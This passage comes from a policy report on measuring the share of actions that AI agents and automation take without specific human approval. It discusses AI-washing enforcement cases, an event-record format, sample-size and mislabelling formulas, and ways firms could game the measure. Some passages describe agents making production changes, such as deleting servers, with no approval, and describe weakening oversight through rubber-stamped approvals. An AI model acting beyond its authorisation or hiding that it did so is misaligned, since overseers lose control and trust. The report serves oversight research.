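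A vendor can also break the law without intending to deceive anyone. The SEC found that Presto had violated a provision for which negligence is enough. Presto added defined terms, averages and exceptions to its filings only after the investigation had begun.

The cases also show the limits of outside scrutiny. Nate's investors asked about human involvement and tried the product, but allegedly still got the wrong answer. Presto's figures misled a financial analyst who followed its shares and thought the figures covered intervention by any human. In both cases, the decisive evidence was internal: executives' messages at Presto, and engineers' reports and an automation dashboard at Nate. A buyer watching a demonstration of an AI SOC agent does not see this kind of evidence.

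Consumer protection law also covers security products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, holds claims aimed at businesses to the same standards as claims aimed at consumers, as Fleischaker (2026) explains for the law firm Holland & Knight in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*. The FTC has also charged vendors that supplied misleading marketing materials for others to use. In *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper counted thirteen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the latest eight concerned marketing to other businesses. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the two firms evidently define such cases differently.

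At least one of the FTC's cases concerned autonomous action. DLA Piper (2025) describes a complaint against the sellers of a conversational AI tool, sometimes called Odin. They advertised that it could "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and replace sales staff. The FTC disputed that it worked as promised.

The case closest to security in Quinn Emanuel's survey is Kubient, an advertising technology company whose software was supposed to detect fake views of online adverts. Kubient told investors that the software had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the company had no data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Kubient's claim was about how well its software detected fraud, and vendors' claims about accuracy need as much scrutiny as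 their claims about autonomy.

These cases penalize false or misleading claims, so vendors have less reason to worry about a figure that is true but hard to compare. Nothing in them would stop the retailer's vendor from advertising the 60% if it described a closed case accurately.

### Reasons to stress human control

Vendors do not always want to look as autonomous as possible. A bank that must document who approved each change will hesitate to buy software that acts alone, and a security chief who has seen an automatic response disconnect a warehouse may hesitate too. Advice to buyers often encourages such caution. In its cybersecurity trends for the year, Gartner (2026) quotes analyst Alex Michaels as saying that leaders who want the full benefit of AI in security operations must "prioritize people as much as technology". Its May release on supply chain software recommends clear guardrails,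 points at which work passes to a person, and ways to audit the system. The note Sangfor distributes advises against tying AI SOC agents to staff cuts.

That note also describes a market split between vendors that aim to automate whole workflows and vendors that aim to help existing staff. The two groups have reason to publish different rows of the retailer's table. The first would advertise that AI closed 60% of cases alone, and the second that people started or approved 88% of response actions. A buyer might conclude that the products work very differently, even though both figures could describe the same software on the same day.

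Some vendors advertise both autonomy and human control. Palo Alto Networks' *AI is making adversaries 100x faster* says that "autonomous security is the only answer" and promises agents that keep the customer "100% in control", with human approval "when needed". The company's other page on the platform says that releasing autonomous agents without tight control is "a recipe for disaster". These statements are compatible if customers set limits in advance and approve only the riskier steps. But they don't specify how many steps need approval, so readers can't use them to estimate the share of actions taken without it.

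The same company may also change its emphasis to suit its audience. The retailer could truthfully tell investors, as evidence of efficiency, that 95.6% of its cloud changes happen without anyone's approval. It could tell a regulator worried about AI that AI agents acting without approval make only 0.6% of those changes. Presto changed its emphasis in October 2023, when it first told investors that off-site workers entered, reviewed and corrected orders. Its earlier rates had left these workers out, and it now said they were there to ensure accuracy.

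Marking down every published figure by a standard amount would be a mistake, because a vendor that sells speed will tend to choose high figures and one that sells to cautious buyers will tend to choose low ones. A reader who knows which buyers a vendor wants can better guess the direction of the bias, but its size depends on counts that the vendor has not published.

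## What an independent measurement programme would need

An independent programme would have to ask the firms whose systems change for the counts that vendors leave out. Its parts are familiar from official statistics and auditing, and a few formulas give a rough estimate of its size. It would be harder to get firms to take part and to keep the definition from changing once people have a stake in the results.

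### A definition fixed in advance

The organisers should publish their counting rules before they see any data. Otherwise they could choose whichever accurate figure suited them, as the retailer's marketing department could.

The rules used so far settle most of the definition. A standing authorisation does not count as specific approval, silence does not count as consent, and a person's own actions count in the total but not in the unapproved share. The programme would still have to choose a scope. A reasonable choice is every completed change to a production system during one calendar quarter, with each request counted as one action. A quarter is long enough to include weeks with few incidents and weeks with many.

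The weights are harder to agree on. For the retailer, giving more weight to changes made by agents, pipelines and people lowered the cloud share from 95.6% to 26%, and statistical methods could not determine which weight was right. The programme can avoid the dispute by sorting actions into classes, weighting them equally within each, and publishing a separate share for each class. Readers who want a single figure can then apply their own weights.

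### Classes of action

Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes of agent action, ordered by how reversible and consequential they are. Reading, analysing, drafting and recommending come first, and none of these counts as an action here. Moving funds and filing reports with a regulator come near the end.

The list suits a bank's business better than its server room. Changing permissions and deploying to production share one class, which Hsu and colleagues describe as irreversible and risk-amplifying. Nearly everything that an autoscaler, a pipeline or a cloud agent does would land in it. A programme for cloud and security work needs finer divisions there, perhaps these:

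| Class | Example | If the action is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Adding another identical server | The firm wastes a little money |
| Local containment | Isolating one laptop or disabling one account | One person cannot work until someone reverses it |
| Shared service | Restarting a live website or blocking a shared address | Many people lose service for a while |
| Access | Granting permissions or changing an approval rule | Someone may use the new access before anyone withdraws it |
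| Destruction | Deleting a database | The loss may be permanent |

A query can classify most actions by request name and resource type. Deleting a server is harder to classify because it belongs under capacity if an identical server can take over, but under destruction if the server held the only copy of some data. The log entry looks the same either way, so firms would have to tag the resources that hold such data.

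An action's class should reflect its worst plausible effect, not its usual one. The automation that emptied DynamoDB's main DNS record was making what looked like a routine update, which a scheme based on typical effects would have classed as harmless.

### A common event record

Firms then need to record each action in a shared format. The example below shows the completed record for the deletion under Maria Lopez's role, which could not be attributed from the audit log alone.

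| Field | Example | Other possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Action and time | Delete server, 02:14 | |
| Actor type | AI agent | Person, pipeline, conventional automation, mixed system, undetermined |
| Authority relied on | Specific approval | Standing rule (with its number), none found |
| Approver | Maria Lopez, stored as a code | None |
| Approval time | 02:13 | None, or a time after the action |
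| Environment | Production | Test |
| Outcome | Completed, not reversed | Failed, reversed, caused an incident |

With these fields, the deletion is easy to classify. An agent carried it out, but a person had approved it a minute earlier, so it does not add to the unapproved share. If the approval time were 09:00, the deletion would count as unapproved even though a manager had signed for it.

The record holds facts and does not label actions "autonomous", so someone who thinks a standing rule should count as approval can recalculate the share from the same data.

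No single log holds all of these fields. The actor type would come partly from agents' own identities and from markers such as those AWS adds, and the approval fields would come from tickets, code reviews and chat histories. Some of the values will be guesses. Hsu and colleagues suggest labelling each field in an agent's profile by its origin: measured, checked against the configuration, taken from a document, attested by a named owner, or absent. The same labels would work here, since an approval time from a system log is more reliable than one a manager remembers.

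Mixed systems, which pair a learned detector with a fixed response, need a separate value. Otherwise, each firm would decide for itself whether to call them AI, and the split between AI agents and conventional automation would mean different things at different firms.

The programme should start from each firm's actions rather than a list of its agents, because such lists go out of date quickly. Hsu and colleagues cite a report from the bank BNY that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform.

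### Choosing firms and running the queries

The sample of firms should come from a business register, the list of businesses that a national statistical office uses for its own surveys. Sophos can report only on its own customers, but a register also includes banks that run their own SOCs and manufacturers that have never bought an AI product. The organisers would group the firms in the register by size and industry, then draw a random sample from each group.

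The programme should give large firms a higher chance of selection because they make far more changes. It should always include the biggest cloud providers, since much of their automation never appears in customers' logs. If a firm outsources its security, the programme also needs the security provider's records, and the firm may have to change its contract to get them.

The programme would publish its query code, and each firm would run the queries on its own systems and return only counts. Hsu and colleagues use a similar arrangement for testing agents. At their two lower levels of assurance, the institution compiles or tests the evidence itself, and no data leaves the institution. At the third, an independent assessor runs the tests, and either the institution sends the evidence to the assessor or the assessor works on site.

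A programme could combine the two approaches by letting firms run the queries and having outside checkers examine a random subsample soon afterwards. Checkers should classify each action before they see the query's label.

### How many actions and firms

Suppose the true share in one class is near 20%, and the organisers want a margin of error of ±3 percentage points. If they could draw actions completely at random from all firms at once, they would need

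n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e² = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03² ≈ 683

Here p is the expected share, e is the margin of error and n is the number of actions. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, so about 95 of every 100 such samples would give an estimate within three percentage points of the true share.

Real samples are clustered, because the organisers have to pick firms first and then actions within them. Actions from the same firm tend to resemble each other. If one setting lets software disable accounts without approval, the fiftieth disabled account adds almost no information beyond the first. The within-firm correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two actions from one firm are no more alike than two from different firms, and 1 if each firm's actions are all approved or all unapproved.

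The design effect, D, is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for the clustering. With m actions from each firm,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If m is 50 and ρ is 0.3, D is 15.7. The programme then needs about 10,700 actions, from some 215 firms. Changing the number of actions per firm has a surprisingly small effect on the number of firms:

| Actions per firm | Design effect | Actions needed | Firms needed |
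|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 683 | 683 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2,527 | 253 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 10,723 | 215 |
| 500 | 150.7 | 102,928 | 206 |

The programme would need at least about 205 firms, however many actions each one supplies. Even reading every log entry at 100 firms would leave a margin of error of about ±4.3 points. A billion actions from a vendor can therefore be worse evidence than a few thousand from well-chosen firms.

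The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption. It implies that firms' shares have a standard deviation of about 22 points around the average, which seems plausible but may be too low where a vendor's default almost entirely determines a firm's share. If ρ were 0.6, the programme would need 416 firms, and if it were 0.1, it would need 81. A pilot should therefore estimate ρ before the budget is set. Unequal firm sizes would increase the number of firms needed.

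Rare actions need their own samples. If one action in a thousand destroys data, a random sample of 10,700 actions would include about 11 that do, too few for a reliable estimate. The organisers should take up to 50 actions of each class from every firm. They can use the same 215 firms for all five classes, except any class in which many of the firms have no actions.

These formulas assume that every selected firm takes part. If one in four agrees, the organisers have to approach 860 firms to get 215. The firms that agree may well be those with the tidiest records, and a larger sample would not remove that bias.

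### Correcting labelling errors

The queries will mislabel some actions, and the hand-checked subsample shows how often, measured as sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the proportion of unapproved actions that the query labels unapproved. Specificity is the proportion of actions approved or performed by a person that the query does not label unapproved.

The observed share combines correct labels with false ones:

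observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share, p, gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the query labels 20% of actions unapproved, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, then p is 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%. The query misses 10% of unapproved actions and wrongly labels 5% of approved actions as unapproved. Because approved actions are much more common, the wrong labels outnumber the misses, so the corrected share is below 20%.

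The correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.85 widens a margin of ±3 points to about ±3.5, and the two rates are themselves estimates. Suppose checkers examine 500 actions, of which 400 were approved or performed by a person, and the query labelled 380 of those 400 correctly. The estimated specificity is then 0.95, with a margin of about ±2 points. A specificity of 0.93 would give a corrected share of 15.7%, and 0.97 would give 19.5%.

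When the share is small, labelling errors can be larger than the share itself. If the query labels 4% of some class unapproved and the two rates are as before, the formula gives about −1%. Because a share can't be negative, this result suggests that false labels could account for every one of those actions. Unapproved changes by AI agents made up only 0.6% of the retailer's cloud changes. To track such a small share, a programme needs either a specificity well above 0.99 or a hand check of every change that the query attributes to an unapproved agent.

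The correction also assumes that the query's error rates are the same everywhere. They probably differ, because a firm that keeps approvals in a chat program will lose more of them than one that uses tickets. The checkers should report both error rates by class and by type of approval system. They should also widen the published range to account for actions they cannot resolve, rather than leave those actions out.

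### What earlier programmes got wrong

Regulators have already tried to measure how far firms let AI act alone. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported on a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. In that survey, 55% of AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and 2% involved fully autonomous decisions.

A use case is a poor unit for this purpose, because a fraud filter that blocks a million payments counts the same as a tool that somebody opens twice a year. It is also unclear whether the chart counts use cases or firms, since its title refers to use cases and its subtitle to a percentage of firms. Firms did rate the materiality of each use case, meaning its impact on the business, and rated 16% as high. These ratings are close to the classes proposed above, but the section on automated decisions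 does not break them down by materiality, so readers cannot tell whether the autonomous 2% were trivial.

The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), asked about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, which contained the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and 2% had deployed agents with broad autonomy.

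The earlier 2% is a share of use cases and the later 2% is a share of firms, so the matching figures are not evidence of stability. The later figure represents about two of 105 firms. Even if those firms had been a random sample, the true share could have been anywhere from a fraction of a percent to about 7%. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) describes the survey as voluntary, so the sample was not random. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the participating firms.

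DIGIT's more relevant finding is that 46% of the firms had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules. A predefined rule is often a standing authorisation, so many of those agents' actions may run without specific approval. A further category, at 22%, covered agents that need human approval only for certain actions. The 2% figure alone therefore does not show that unapproved action by agents is rare in British finance.

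California's reports on self-driving cars avoided some of these faults. Every company with a testing permit had to file reports, which included the miles driven and so supplied a denominator. The California DMV's announcement, *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles*, covers the year to November 2025. Companies also had to report each "disengagement", which the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safe operation required it.

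Test drivers have to judge what safe operation requires, so a company whose drivers took over at the first sign of trouble would report more disengagements than one whose drivers waited, even if the cars were identical. The California DMV explained in the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules that it had dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old measure had counted precautionary and routine interventions. Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only when the driver is responding to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably.

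California adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new measures, alongside miles travelled. Companies had lobbied for the narrower definition to avoid what they saw as burdensome over-reporting. They stood to benefit from the change, but their criticism of the old definition was fair.

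The unapproved share could fail in the same way if people treated it as a safety score. A firm can have a high share because it automates sensibly or because it has lost control of its agents. The outcome field in the event record would help distinguish these cases by letting the programme compare how often approved and unapproved actions of the same class had to be reversed. However, firms may reserve approval for harder cases, which would make approved actions look worse.

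A 2020 executive order required most US federal agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI. An inventory could help a programme find systems to examine, but counting its entries would not measure the number of actions, because one system may act once a month and another thousands of times a day. The British use cases have the same weakness. The inventories also leave out autoscalers and other conventional automation, so they cannot supply the full denominator.

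The SANS survey of SOCs is the best model for publishing data. Crowley promised to release the de-identified responses with the analysis notebooks, and invited researchers to submit their own analyses. Publishing the code matters as much as publishing the data, because it lets outsiders see how changing a definition affects the result. The survey also shows the risk of a long questionnaire, since all 444 respondents completed the first part but only about 150 completed the second, which covered metrics. The British survey had a similar gap, between 196 firms and 105. Running queries on existing logs would take less of respondents' time but more work from their engineers.

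### Who could run it

A statistical office has the business register, experience in sampling firms and protecting confidential returns and, in many countries, the legal power to require answers. It lacks staff who can tell an autoscaler's role from an agent's. Governments already survey firms about AI. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, combines a survey with in-depth interviews on subjects such as how often firms use AI and what they spend on it. Requesting log counts would ask much more of firms.

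Financial regulators know their firms' systems and can demand records from them, but only within their own sector. A bank may also hesitate to give its supervisor evidence that changes ran without the required approval. The regulator would have to promise not to use the programme's data for enforcement, and firms would have to believe that promise.

Universities have less to gain from any particular result, and researchers can reach many firms. For *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), researchers from central banks and universities surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. But an executive can answer survey questions alone in a few minutes, whereas access to production logs requires lawyers and engineers. A university can't compel a firm to grant that access. It can offer recognition, as *The 2026 Global AI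 in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) does by printing some participants' logos, but a security department might prefer to keep its participation secret.

Auditors already work inside many firms and know how to test whether a control works. But the firms pay them, and their clients are not a random sample. An independent audit also doesn't make results comparable. Hsu and colleagues state that even their third level, which uses an outside assessor, supports no comparison with any other system, because each test takes place in the firm's own environment. Shares could be compared only if every auditor used the same definition and queries.

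No single body has everything the programme needs, so it makes most sense to divide the work. The statistical office would draw the sample and hold the counts, university researchers would maintain the definition and the code, and auditors would do the hand checks under contract to the programme instead of the firm being checked. Regulators could make participation compulsory in their own sectors.

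### The audits agreed in the United States

Six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) are about to hire outside auditors, which might seem to provide much of this. They signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set dates for several of the accord's goals, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

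Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor to check how safe its models are, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that control standards and board reviews follow in January. Missing a date carries no penalty (Faisal, 2026), and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

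These audits concern the developers' models, so an auditor would have no reason to open a retailer's change tickets to check whether its staff approved the agent that deleted a server. The list of signatories also has large gaps. Of the three big cloud providers, only Google signed, so the accord does not bind Amazon or Microsoft.

The January standards could still help. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against unintended system access among the accord's subjects. If the standards require each company to log what its own agents change and who allowed it, six large AI developers would start keeping something close to the event record. That would be useful practice for a wider programme, but these six companies would not represent ordinary firms.

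### Objections

Confidentiality is the easiest objection to meet. Firms keep their raw logs and share only counts by class. The organisers can withhold any figure that rests on fewer than, say, ten firms or that comes mostly from one. They must also check that nobody can work out a withheld figure by subtracting the published ones from a total. On-site checkers would see sensitive records, as auditors do now, and would need the same duty of confidentiality.

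Security staff may worry more about attackers. An attacker who knows that a firm's software disables accounts without human approval could trigger it deliberately and lock out the firm's own administrators. A national figure published months later would be little help, because it would not identify a firm and vendors' public documentation already describes which responses run automatically by default. A file of each firm's standing rules would be valuable to an attacker, which is a good reason for the programme never to collect one.

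The labour required is a more serious problem. If checkers examine ten actions by hand at each of 215 firms and spend 20 minutes on each, they need about 720 hours, plus travel. Connecting the logs would take much longer. At two working weeks per firm, engineers would spend 2,150 days, or roughly ten person-years, before any counting began. Both times are guesses, but the ratio between them is probably about right. Vendors could save the most work by building a standard export into widely used products, so that each customer would not have to build its own.

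Firms could also game the measure. Suppose a firm makes 80 approved changes and 20 unapproved ones, a share of 20%. If it splits each approved change into ten smaller requests, the share falls to 20 / 820, or 2.4%, even though its oversight has not improved. The queries can limit this by merging requests that carry out one approved change, but firms will dispute where one change ends. A firm could also move risky work into accounts labelled "test", which checkers can catch by seeing whether real customers depend on those accounts.

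A firm could also lower its reported share by making its agents ask permission for everything and letting staff approve the requests without reading them. No definition based on recorded decisions can prevent this, but the programme could expose the worst cases by reporting how long approvals take and how often staff catch errors inserted as a test. It can reduce the incentive by not publishing a ranking of firms. If a regulator later attached a limit or penalty to the share, the incentive would return, and figures from before and after the change would not be comparable.

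The definition will need some changes as products change. Each time, the organisers should calculate the share under both the old and new definitions for at least a year, so that readers can see how much of any change in the share comes from the new definition.

### A minimum version and a full one

A programme could start with 40 firms rather than 215. With 50 actions from each, the same assumptions give a margin of about ±7 points. That is too wide to track yearly changes but narrow enough to distinguish a share of 10% from one of 50%, and published figures differ by far more than 7 points.

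| | Minimum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 40, drawn from a register in one sector | At least 215, across the economy |
| Actions | Local containment and destruction | All five classes, with extra samples of rare ones |
| Records | One cloud log and one security product per firm | All major logs, with providers' records for outsourced work |
| Hand checks | About 500 in total | At least ten per firm, by outside checkers |
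| Evidence on approvals | Approver and time | Also approval times and inserted errors |
| Frequency | One quarter | Every year, with overlapping definitions when the rules change |

The smaller version can save money by covering less, but it should keep the random sample of firms, the published queries, the undetermined group and the separate counts for AI agents, mixed systems and conventional automation. Recruiting forty volunteers through a vendor would cost even less, but the resulting figure would be like those already in circulation.

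The pilot's most valuable result might be its estimate of ρ. If firms are much alike, the full programme becomes affordable. If each firm approves either nearly all of its actions or almost none, then a firm's settings predict its share almost as well as its logs do, and a simpler survey of those settings could replace much of the counting.
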